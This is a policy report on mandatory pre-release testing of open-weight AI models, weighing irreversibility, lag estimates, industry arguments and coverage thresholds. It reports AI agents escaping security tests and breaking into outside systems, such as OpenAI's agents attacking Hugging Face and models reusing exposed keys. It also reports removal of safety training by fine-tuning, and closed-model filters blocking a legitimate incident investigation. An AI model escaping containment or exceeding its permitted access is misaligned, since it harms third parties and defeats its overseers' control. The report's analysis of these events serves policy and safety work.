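# Mandatory pre-release testing of open-weight AI models

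## Open weights and what a testing mandate asks

Under mandatory pre-release testing, a developer may not publish an open-weight AI model until someone has tested it for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer cannot take the files back after publication, which is the main reason some people want the test to come first. Governments have not settled whether to require it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a debate in which some would put special requirements on these models, such as more rigorous testing, while others would exempt them from rules that apply to other models.

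### What weights are and what a download allows

A language model consists of files of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the model does its task well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model at the start of December 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has the files for download and a few lines of code that load them.

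Anyone who has the files can run the model without connecting to the developer, so sensitive data can stay on site. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Bengio and colleagues mention models that people have adapted for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals.

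A model's size puts some limit on who can run and modify it. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. But a well-equipped team only has to modify a model once and publish the result, and people without those skills can then download it.

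The press often calls these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets people use and change it freely. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training code and an adequate description of the training data, which most developers don't release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Some models are fully open. A Swiss public consortium, for example, released weights, data and training code together. Licences also vary. Meta attached restrictive conditions to its Llama models, and Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence.

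For a testing mandate, the important distinction is whether the developer publishes the model's weights. Without the training dataset, outsiders have a harder time studying the model and cannot check what the developer filtered out of the data, but anyone with the weights can still run or fine-tune it.

### From training to the first fault

Before release, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights has the same options as one that plans to sell access to an equally capable model through a service. Both can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. During testing, both can still delay, retrain or abandon the model. But they need to learn different things from the tests, because the closed developer will release its model with other protections around it and the open developer will release the model alone.

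Users of a closed model send their requests to computers that the developer runs. The developer can monitor the requests, screen them with classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous questions or answers) and ban users who keep making dangerous requests. The developer of an open-weight model can run a service with the same controls, but they don't apply to copies on other people's machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and adds that refusal training, which does carry over to copies, is often easy to reverse.

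A developer loses control of an open-weight model when it uploads the weights, which can be well after it announces the model. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In that interval, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body within the federal standards agency NIST that tests AI models, made a preliminary joint assessment of its cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company had promised the weights for 4 November. For those twelve days Moonshot had every control that a closed developer has. Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then to customers of its hosted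 service, and released the weights to the public only after the safety evaluations were complete.

Suppose that three months after release, a researcher finds that a certain kind of request gets both models to help write malware. The closed model's developer can add a filter the same afternoon, and every user gets the fix whether they want it or not. It can also search its logs for people who had already made such requests and, if the problem is bad enough, switch the model off.

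The open developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to delete the old one. Bengio and colleagues think such deletions are a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a saved copy. Products built on the old weights keep the flaw unless the companies that made them update, which they have no obligation to do. The developer also has no logs to search. It does benefit from openness, because many more people can examine the model, and some of them will find or repair faults that its own staff missed.

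The contrast between open and closed models can be overstated. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use it to override safeguards, even though the weights never leave the company. But the developer can still end a customer's access.

### The parts of a testing mandate

A testing mandate legally requires the developer of an open-weight model to test it before release, the last point at which the developer still has all of these controls. Anyone drafting a mandate must make six choices, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a convenient example for working through them.

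The law must define which models it covers. It could use training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) or measured capability, and it must also specify how to treat the fine-tuned versions of Kimi that other people will upload. The law must then make someone responsible for ensuring that testing happens. Moonshot is the obvious candidate, but it is in China, and a legislature elsewhere may find it easier to put the duty on a hosting site or a company that deploys the model. The developer, a private auditor or a public body like CAISI could do the testing.

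The test may cover the model as Moonshot would ship it or after evaluators have tried to make it as dangerous as they can, and the results can be very different. The mandate also has to define what result counts as failing. A drafter could set that standard as a fixed level of ability or as marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from models and tools already available. The last element is the consequence of failure, which could be a ban on publishing the weights, a period of restricted access or a fine. A law with no consequence for failure is effectively a reporting requirement.

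Two similar policies require much less than a testing mandate. One is a duty to publish a safety policy. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, mostly voluntarily, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write practices of this kind into law. Under such a duty, a company still chooses its own tests and pass mark, so it can comply with a weak policy. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is a fairly demanding example. It recommends suspending a release when a model crosses defined red lines, but nobody can compel a developer to follow it.

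Under voluntary testing, the developer can decline. A White House framework of this type reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Governments do test open models without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download the weights, but this testing happens after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, when the weights had been public for 22 days, and found, among other things, that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits. Under a mandate, someone would have had that result before release and would have had to decide what to do about it.

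### How far open models trail closed ones

Much of the argument over a mandate depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If they lag by years, a new open model adds little to what closed services already offer, and there is ample time to prepare. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before the same abilities circulate without safeguards.

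The most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the estimate. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

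Epoch AI, a research group, instead averages the gap over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model on its composite index and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recomputed them many times from resampled data and counted the open model as level if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. The average gap was four months by this measure, and six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright. Differences in how analysts define "caught up" may therefore explain much of the disagreement between published figures.

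CAISI reached a larger number for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each question *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found DeepSeek V4 about level with GPT-5, a model some eight months older. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the lag was about two months.

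The two-month and eight-month figures for the same model differ widely, partly because public test questions circulate online, where they can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models towards them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Epoch AI also finds that open models do worse on private benchmarks, and thinks it plausible that their developers optimise harder for the public ones.

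Secrecy probably explains only part of the gap between CAISI's figure and DeepSeek's. DeepSeek V4 also trailed on CAISI's hacking benchmark (32% against 46%), whose problems CAISI drew from an existing training platform. Some of the gap must therefore come from which skills a developer reports. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, which is a good reason to trust its figure over DeepSeek's.

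For a law about dangerous capabilities, the gap between open and closed models in a dangerous field is more useful than a general average, and cyber has the best data. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and found it comparable to closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It warns that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

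Three to eight months seems a fair range for the lag in 2026, with the private tests giving estimates towards the upper end. All these estimates compare models the public can use. Closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable systems, so open-weight models are likely further behind the best model in existence.

### Who makes the strongest open models, and who uses them

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, it overtook models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on Artificial Analysis's main index, and Franzen reported that it also overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Z.ai leads on cyber capabilities. American companies are releasing more open-weight models after a lean period. OpenAI published two in August 2025, its first since 2019, and Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is still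 about three months behind the best Chinese one. A US mandate that bound only domestic developers would therefore miss the most capable open-weight models.

Use is harder to measure than capability, because a copy running on a private server sends no usage data to anyone. Price and quality give some idea of demand. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open models held the next four, and Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. The price difference can be far larger. One long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

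Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that open models became capable of economically valuable work in the summer of 2026. In their view, nobody did such work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems during a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a much smaller model that runs on a phone without a signal.

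Adoption is also very uneven. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes a crowded market in which only the most successful releases get any use. That would make a mandate easier to carry out than one might expect from the number of uploads, since a rule that covered a few leading models would reach the source of much of what people run.

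## Why irreversible release may call for testing first

The developer of a closed model can treat release as a kind of test, because it can repair or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Finding a hazard before release is more valuable for an open-weight model, because the developer can then prevent harm that it could not stop once others had copies of the model.

### What a test is worth

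An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of a serious hidden hazard, such as an unnoticed ability to break into a common type of business software. If the hazard is there, criminals use it to do $500 million of harm a month. A test catches half of such hazards, and when it catches one the developer repairs the model or keeps it back. The expected saving from the test depends on *T*, the number of months the harm would otherwise last:

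saving = 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million × T = $5 million × T

If the developer can withdraw the model after one month, the test saves $5 million. If the weights are public and the harm lasts twelve months, it saves $60 million. Suppose testing delays the release, which costs $20 million in lost sales and benefits to users. The delay is then worth its cost for the open model but not for the closed one.

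Among a hundred such models, two would have the hazard, and the test would catch one. Catching it would prevent $500 million of harm if the developer would otherwise have withdrawn the model after a month, and $6 billion if the harm would have continued for a year. Delaying all hundred models would cost $2 billion.

The twelve-month figure assumes that nobody else would have published an equally dangerous model during that time. If another developer would have done so after two months, withholding the first model prevents only two months of harm. This lower marginal risk reduces the saving to $10 million, which is too little to justify the delay.

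| Months of harm prevented | Expected saving | Saving minus the $20 million delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the developer withdraws the model) | $5 million | −$15 million |
| 2 (an equally dangerous model appears) | $10 million | −$10 million |
| 4 (break-even) | $20 million | 0 |
| 12 (the harm continues for a year) | $60 million | +$40 million |

Two months is a realistic interval before a replacement model appears. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after it released the less capable GLM-5.2. A replacement weakens the case for testing most when it is not tested itself. If the same mandate covers the second developer, its model may fail too, which would restore some of the benefit of blocking the first. Testing is therefore worth more under a mandate that binds nearly all developers than under one that binds a few companies.

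A mandate that delayed open-weight models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 by several months could be worthwhile, but only if defenders used those months to fix their systems. In the long run, governments may well be unable to keep dangerous models from bad actors. A writer for Lawfare calls the effort "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

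The example also assumes that harm builds up month by month, as it does with cybercrime, but some harms are sudden. If someone needs a model for only a week to make a biological weapon, withdrawing it after a month is too late, whether it is open or closed. The developer of a closed model might still notice the person's requests in time. For sudden disasters, the case for testing first applies to both kinds of model. Irreversibility is a reason to treat open-weight models differently mainly when harm accumulates.

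### Two releases and what followed

A closed model's developer can switch it off. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline temporarily in June 2026 after the US government intervened. Masnick (2026) mentions the episode in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, with some scorn for the government's reasons.

Withdrawing software that anyone could copy may not stop it from spreading, as the hacking tool Artex shows. Artex is open-source software that lets a language model carry out many of the steps of a cyberattack by itself. Its developer put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026, said on 8 October that criminals were abusing it, and eventually took it down. In November, Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that Artex was still spreading through altered versions, archived copies and a commercial edition.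 According to an FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), researchers could see more than 1,600 running copies on the open internet by early November.

Artex is a tool, not a model, and it is much easier to copy and run than a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Its history supports the claim that withdrawing a release fails once copies are circulating. It is weaker evidence that harm from a large model would last a full year, because fewer people have the hardware to keep one running.

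Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing so far to a test before an irreversible release. The company had trained the model to find security flaws, and it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Z.ai then released them under the permissive MIT licence. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are near the state of the art.

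The delay did not keep the capability from the public. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests once researchers had removed its safety training (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Z.ai had delayed the weights because it already knew the model was good at hacking. In the worked example's terms, a test saves money only when someone acts on what it finds. Z.ai's two weeks may have helped its security partners prepare, and they suggest that a competitive company can accept a short delay, but they are not evidence that testing alone prevents harm.

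### Testing without a ban

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and some US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. After some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using models with dangerous capabilities would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to misuse them.

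Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risks are the risks that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk, but he would use the tests to establish whether a particular model is more dangerous, and he mentions research that may make open-weight models safer. He also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks that is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

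In his statement, Amodei calls for testing, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model. The last two measures chiefly address what he calls his primary concern, that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, which he says matters whether or not their models are open. Masnick attacks the position as a ban in disguise, but much of his criticism concerns distillation, which he regards as learning rather than theft. A government could reject Amodei's view of distillation and still adopt a testing mandate.

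In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the Trump administration's voluntary review should include open models. He agrees with the industry that banning them is a terrible idea, but he argues that publishing the weights is a separate business decision that does not make a model any safer. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to test the newer model less for that reason.

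MacCarthy goes further than Amodei in wanting the government to outlaw models that fail testing. He answers the objections that users can strip out safeguards and that such a ban is unenforceable. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2*, a commentary on AI policy, that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone upload any open model.

Neither Amodei nor MacCarthy asks for open-weight models to be tested first. In the worked example, however, a missed hazard lasts longer in an open model, which is a reason to test open models first when testers are scarce. The American framework puts closed models first. This has some merit because the best closed models are some months ahead, so any new danger will probably appear in them first. But a government could use what it learned from those models to decide what to look for in the open ones that follow.

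### The industry letter and the replies to it

The main statement of the opposing case is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The published copy lists 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by early August. OpenAI and Google joined after the letter came out, but Anthropic did not.

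The signatories accept the premise of the irreversibility argument. They write that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but they speak well of rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A testing mandate is compatible with much of this, but it conflicts on timing, because the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm to actual victims, protections would come after the weights are public. If a laboratory demonstration is enough, testing before release is the obvious way to get one.

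#### Defenders need capable models

The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case in their favour. The company first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading closed models for analysis. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that analysis with AI took hours instead of days, and that no stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems.

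OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a security test. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Andrew Ng drew a similar lesson in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, noting that a closed model had done the damage, other closed models had refused to help, and an open model had helped resolve the incident.

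Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion from its own experience, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure. It said the experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organisations use their most capable hacking models. Widening that access would solve the problem of blocked requests, but it would not help a company that must keep its data in-house.

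A mandate would also have delayed GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used in its investigation. If Z.ai had had to wait for CAISI's assessment, the weights would have come out on 8 July instead of 16 June, still in time for the investigation. With a 30-day wait, the longest the current American framework allows for government access, they would have come out on 16 July, the day Hugging Face published its account, and Hugging Face would have needed an older open model. A week or two can therefore matter to defenders, and the worked example's $20 million should include that harm along with the developer's lost sales.

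The evidence is poor for the larger claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who argues that AI will favour attackers for now. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and automated systems handle that kind of feedback well. Defenders often have no such signal, and they work on live systems where a bad patch can cause the outage they were trying to prevent, so a human has to approve each step. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, adds that defenders need the better model first, to find and patch flaws before attackers can look for them, and that releasing a model to everyone at once gives defenders at most equality with attackers.

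Defenders may be at a greater disadvantage in biology than in cybersecurity. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a concern for testers to investigate. If he is right, a hospital or health agency with its own copy of the model would still be far behind an attacker.

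#### Outside scrutiny finds faults

According to the signatories, many researchers working independently will find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards that a single company would miss. The record of Z.ai's models supports the claim about vulnerabilities. CAISI, AISI, Epoch AI and Anthropic have all published findings about GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 without depending on Z.ai for access. Closed models are harder for outsiders to study. Muse Spark 1.1 went on sale on 9 July 2026, but the public learned about its behaviour in testing only when Meta disclosed it on 5 August. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

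But public scrutiny begins only once the weights are released, when the developer can no longer fix downloaded copies. Amodei also doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. A mandate could bring some of that scrutiny forward by giving outside testers early access, as Z.ai did with its security partners. A few selected testers will not find everything that thousands of users would, but models that pass would still get the wider scrutiny after release.

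#### Closed models fail too

Closed models were behind the most alarming incidents of summer 2026. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Before most of these incidents became public, the signatories had warned that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

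This is a good argument against a law that tests only open models, but a poor one for exempting them. MacCarthy points out that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's system. The incidents happened during tests, some of them with the models' usual safeguards turned down, so any law that requires more testing will create more opportunities for such escapes unless it also sets standards for containing the models.

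#### Restrictions concentrate power

If only a few companies offer advanced AI, their customers depend on them and a failure at any one of them affects many people. The signatories call such companies "single points of failure". Open weights let organisations avoid being locked into one provider. Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that a variety of models may protect society from settling into one way of thinking.

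Burak Oktenli applies the argument to mandatory testing in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He writes that a mandate would favour the companies that are already ahead, because small developers cannot absorb months of legal and compliance costs as large companies can. He argues that it would also help China by making American open models slower and more expensive to release. Masnick similarly argues that restrictions in general would lead developers to build on open models from other countries instead.

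Amodei's exemption for less capable models answers part of this, because most small developers would never face a test. MacCarthy answers the point about China by proposing that every model, foreign or domestic, comply before entering the American market. Neither reply helps a small company that builds a very capable model, and neither addresses the deeper problem that a closed developer can pass a test by pointing to its monitoring and filters, which an open developer cannot offer. If regulators judge models by what a determined user could do with them, the most capable open models may fail where equally capable closed ones pass. The mandate would then in effect ban those open models, even though nobody had proposed a ban. Supporters of mandatory testing have to accept that possibility, and it is the best reason to take the concentration argument seriously.

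#### Test the system that runs

Oktenli also defends the American exemption by arguing that a test of the original weights soon goes out of date. People fine-tune and compress an open model and connect it to other tools, so within days they may be using something that the government never examined but seems to have approved. He would encourage developers to publish reproducible evaluations and would require tests of high-risk systems as deployed, with their tools, permissions and network access.

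Testing at deployment makes sense for a bank or a power company, where an agent's permissions matter as much as its underlying model. But a criminal who runs a model on a private server will not submit it for testing, so the last chance to intervene is before the weights are public.

### Who gains from a mandate

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and open-weight models compete with them on price. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules written in the name of safety protect the largest companies from competition. Axios says that closed labs stand to benefit. The Next Web points out that Anthropic also has a direct commercial grievance because, according to the White House, Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable.

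Anthropic would have to submit its own models under the rule it proposes. It also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. This counts in Anthropic's favour, though less than it may seem, because a company that already employs large testing teams loses little when testing becomes compulsory, while a new competitor has to build those teams from scratch.

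The other side has interests too. Artzi notes that Nvidia gains when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face's business is hosting models, and Nvidia has since agreed to buy it. OpenAI signed the letter after warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Interests this large are a reason to distrust any company's own estimate of the risks and to want someone else to run the tests. They don't settle whether the tests are worthwhile, and The Next Web makes the same point about Anthropic's safety case.

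### What is known about misuse

Until the autumn of 2026, people who feared open-weight hacking models could point to little actual harm. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that criminals could now direct teams of hacking agents in private. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported similar concerns among security researchers. But as late as 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

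Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide unauthorised access to hosted models. This is official evidence that attackers are using open-weight models, but it does not show how much of the rise is due to them, because some attackers rent closed models instead and all of them benefit from the frameworks.

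It is similarly hard to tell how much GLM-5.3 contributed to the attacks on the best-documented victims. The FBI's alert links Artex to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In some break-ins, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. But Artex works with any language model, and it appeared in the same month as GLM-5.3's weights, so the timing of the increase can't show which contributed more.

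The NCSC also gives reasons not to exaggerate the harm. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect, though the agency warns that this may change. So far AI seems to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. That supports the claim that open-weight models add to the harm, but it also means that ordinary security work would provide some of the benefit of a testing mandate.

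Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and advocates open models, has tried to judge how well the warnings have held up. When Anthropic announced its hacking model Claude Mythos in April 2026, some commentators said it would be a disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold, and more than a month after its release he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos been open. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He describes an expensive, forced change in how the software industry works. He also stresses that an attacker needs much more than a vulnerability. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3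 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a real attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

Models with their safeguards removed are easy to find. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 that were labelled as such, according to Stokel-Walker. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking, but the same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which had signed the July letter, said in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". The number of uploads doesn't measure how often people misuse these models, and some users simply want a model that answers every question.

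The evidence on biology is much thinner. MacCarthy mentions a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a modified Chinese open-weight model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The answer may not have been correct, and even someone with a correct one would still have to carry out difficult laboratory work. But waiting for demonstrated harm would be most dangerous in biology, so the case for testing biological capabilities before release has to rest on what the tests can measure rather than on a record of attacks.

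## Which open-weight models the rules cover

No government could test every open-weight model, and few of them are worth testing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025. Among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others. A testing mandate has to pick out the few models that could do serious damage, preferably without fully testing every model. Lawmakers have used four criteria: the amount of computing used in training, what the model can do, how much money the developer makes, and how the developer releases the model.

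### Four ways to draw the line

Most of the laws start with training compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights came out in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ and the usual American one is 10²⁶, so Llama 3.1 is over the first and under the second.

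Many newer open models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, which saves a lot of computing. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to make R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The further training that produced R1 added comparatively little, so R1, one of the most discussed open models of 2025, would have fallen below both thresholds.

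An outsider can't work out how much compute trained a model from the size of its download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Suppose Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens. If the model used every parameter for every token, training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the American threshold. If it used 5% of them for each token, training took 2.5 × 10²⁵, enough for the European rules but not the American ones. A regulator would need Moonshot's records to know which figure is right.

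A compute threshold also becomes less reliable over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and distillation can give a smaller model much of a larger one's ability. A threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year, so regulators need to be able to lower it. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill on the most advanced models, would only let them raise it.

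Measured capability is closer than training compute to what a mandate is meant to control. A rule covering any model that scored above 80% on the CyberGym hacking benchmark would have covered GLM-5.3, whatever its training compute. But someone has to test a model first to find out whether the rule applies. Public benchmarks could serve as a cheap screen, with only the high scorers going on to full tests. A developer could try to stay under the threshold by publishing a version with weaker hacking skills. That might be a good outcome, unless someone can restore the skills with a little fine-tuning.

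A capability threshold that moves with the best models, such as "state of the art", can miss open models whose abilities were reviewed earlier in closed ones. Open models trail closed ones by some months, so by the time an open model can do what made a closed one worth reviewing, the best models are more capable and the open model falls below the threshold. The government then reviews each new ability only in a closed model, which its developer can switch off, and not in the later open model, which nobody can switch off. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym two months after the US government's intervention had taken Fable 5 offline. A fixed threshold, set at the level that first caused concern, would cover both models.

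Revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance. Amazon's revenue is far above any threshold lawmakers have proposed, so these thresholds would not exempt its open model Ergo. They might exempt Z.ai's models, because the state laws set the threshold at $500 million and the prospectus for Z.ai's Hong Kong listing gave its 2024 revenue as 312 million yuan, about $43 million. Yet Z.ai makes the open-weight models with the strongest cyber capabilities. It seems fair to vary the paperwork with a company's revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to which models need testing.

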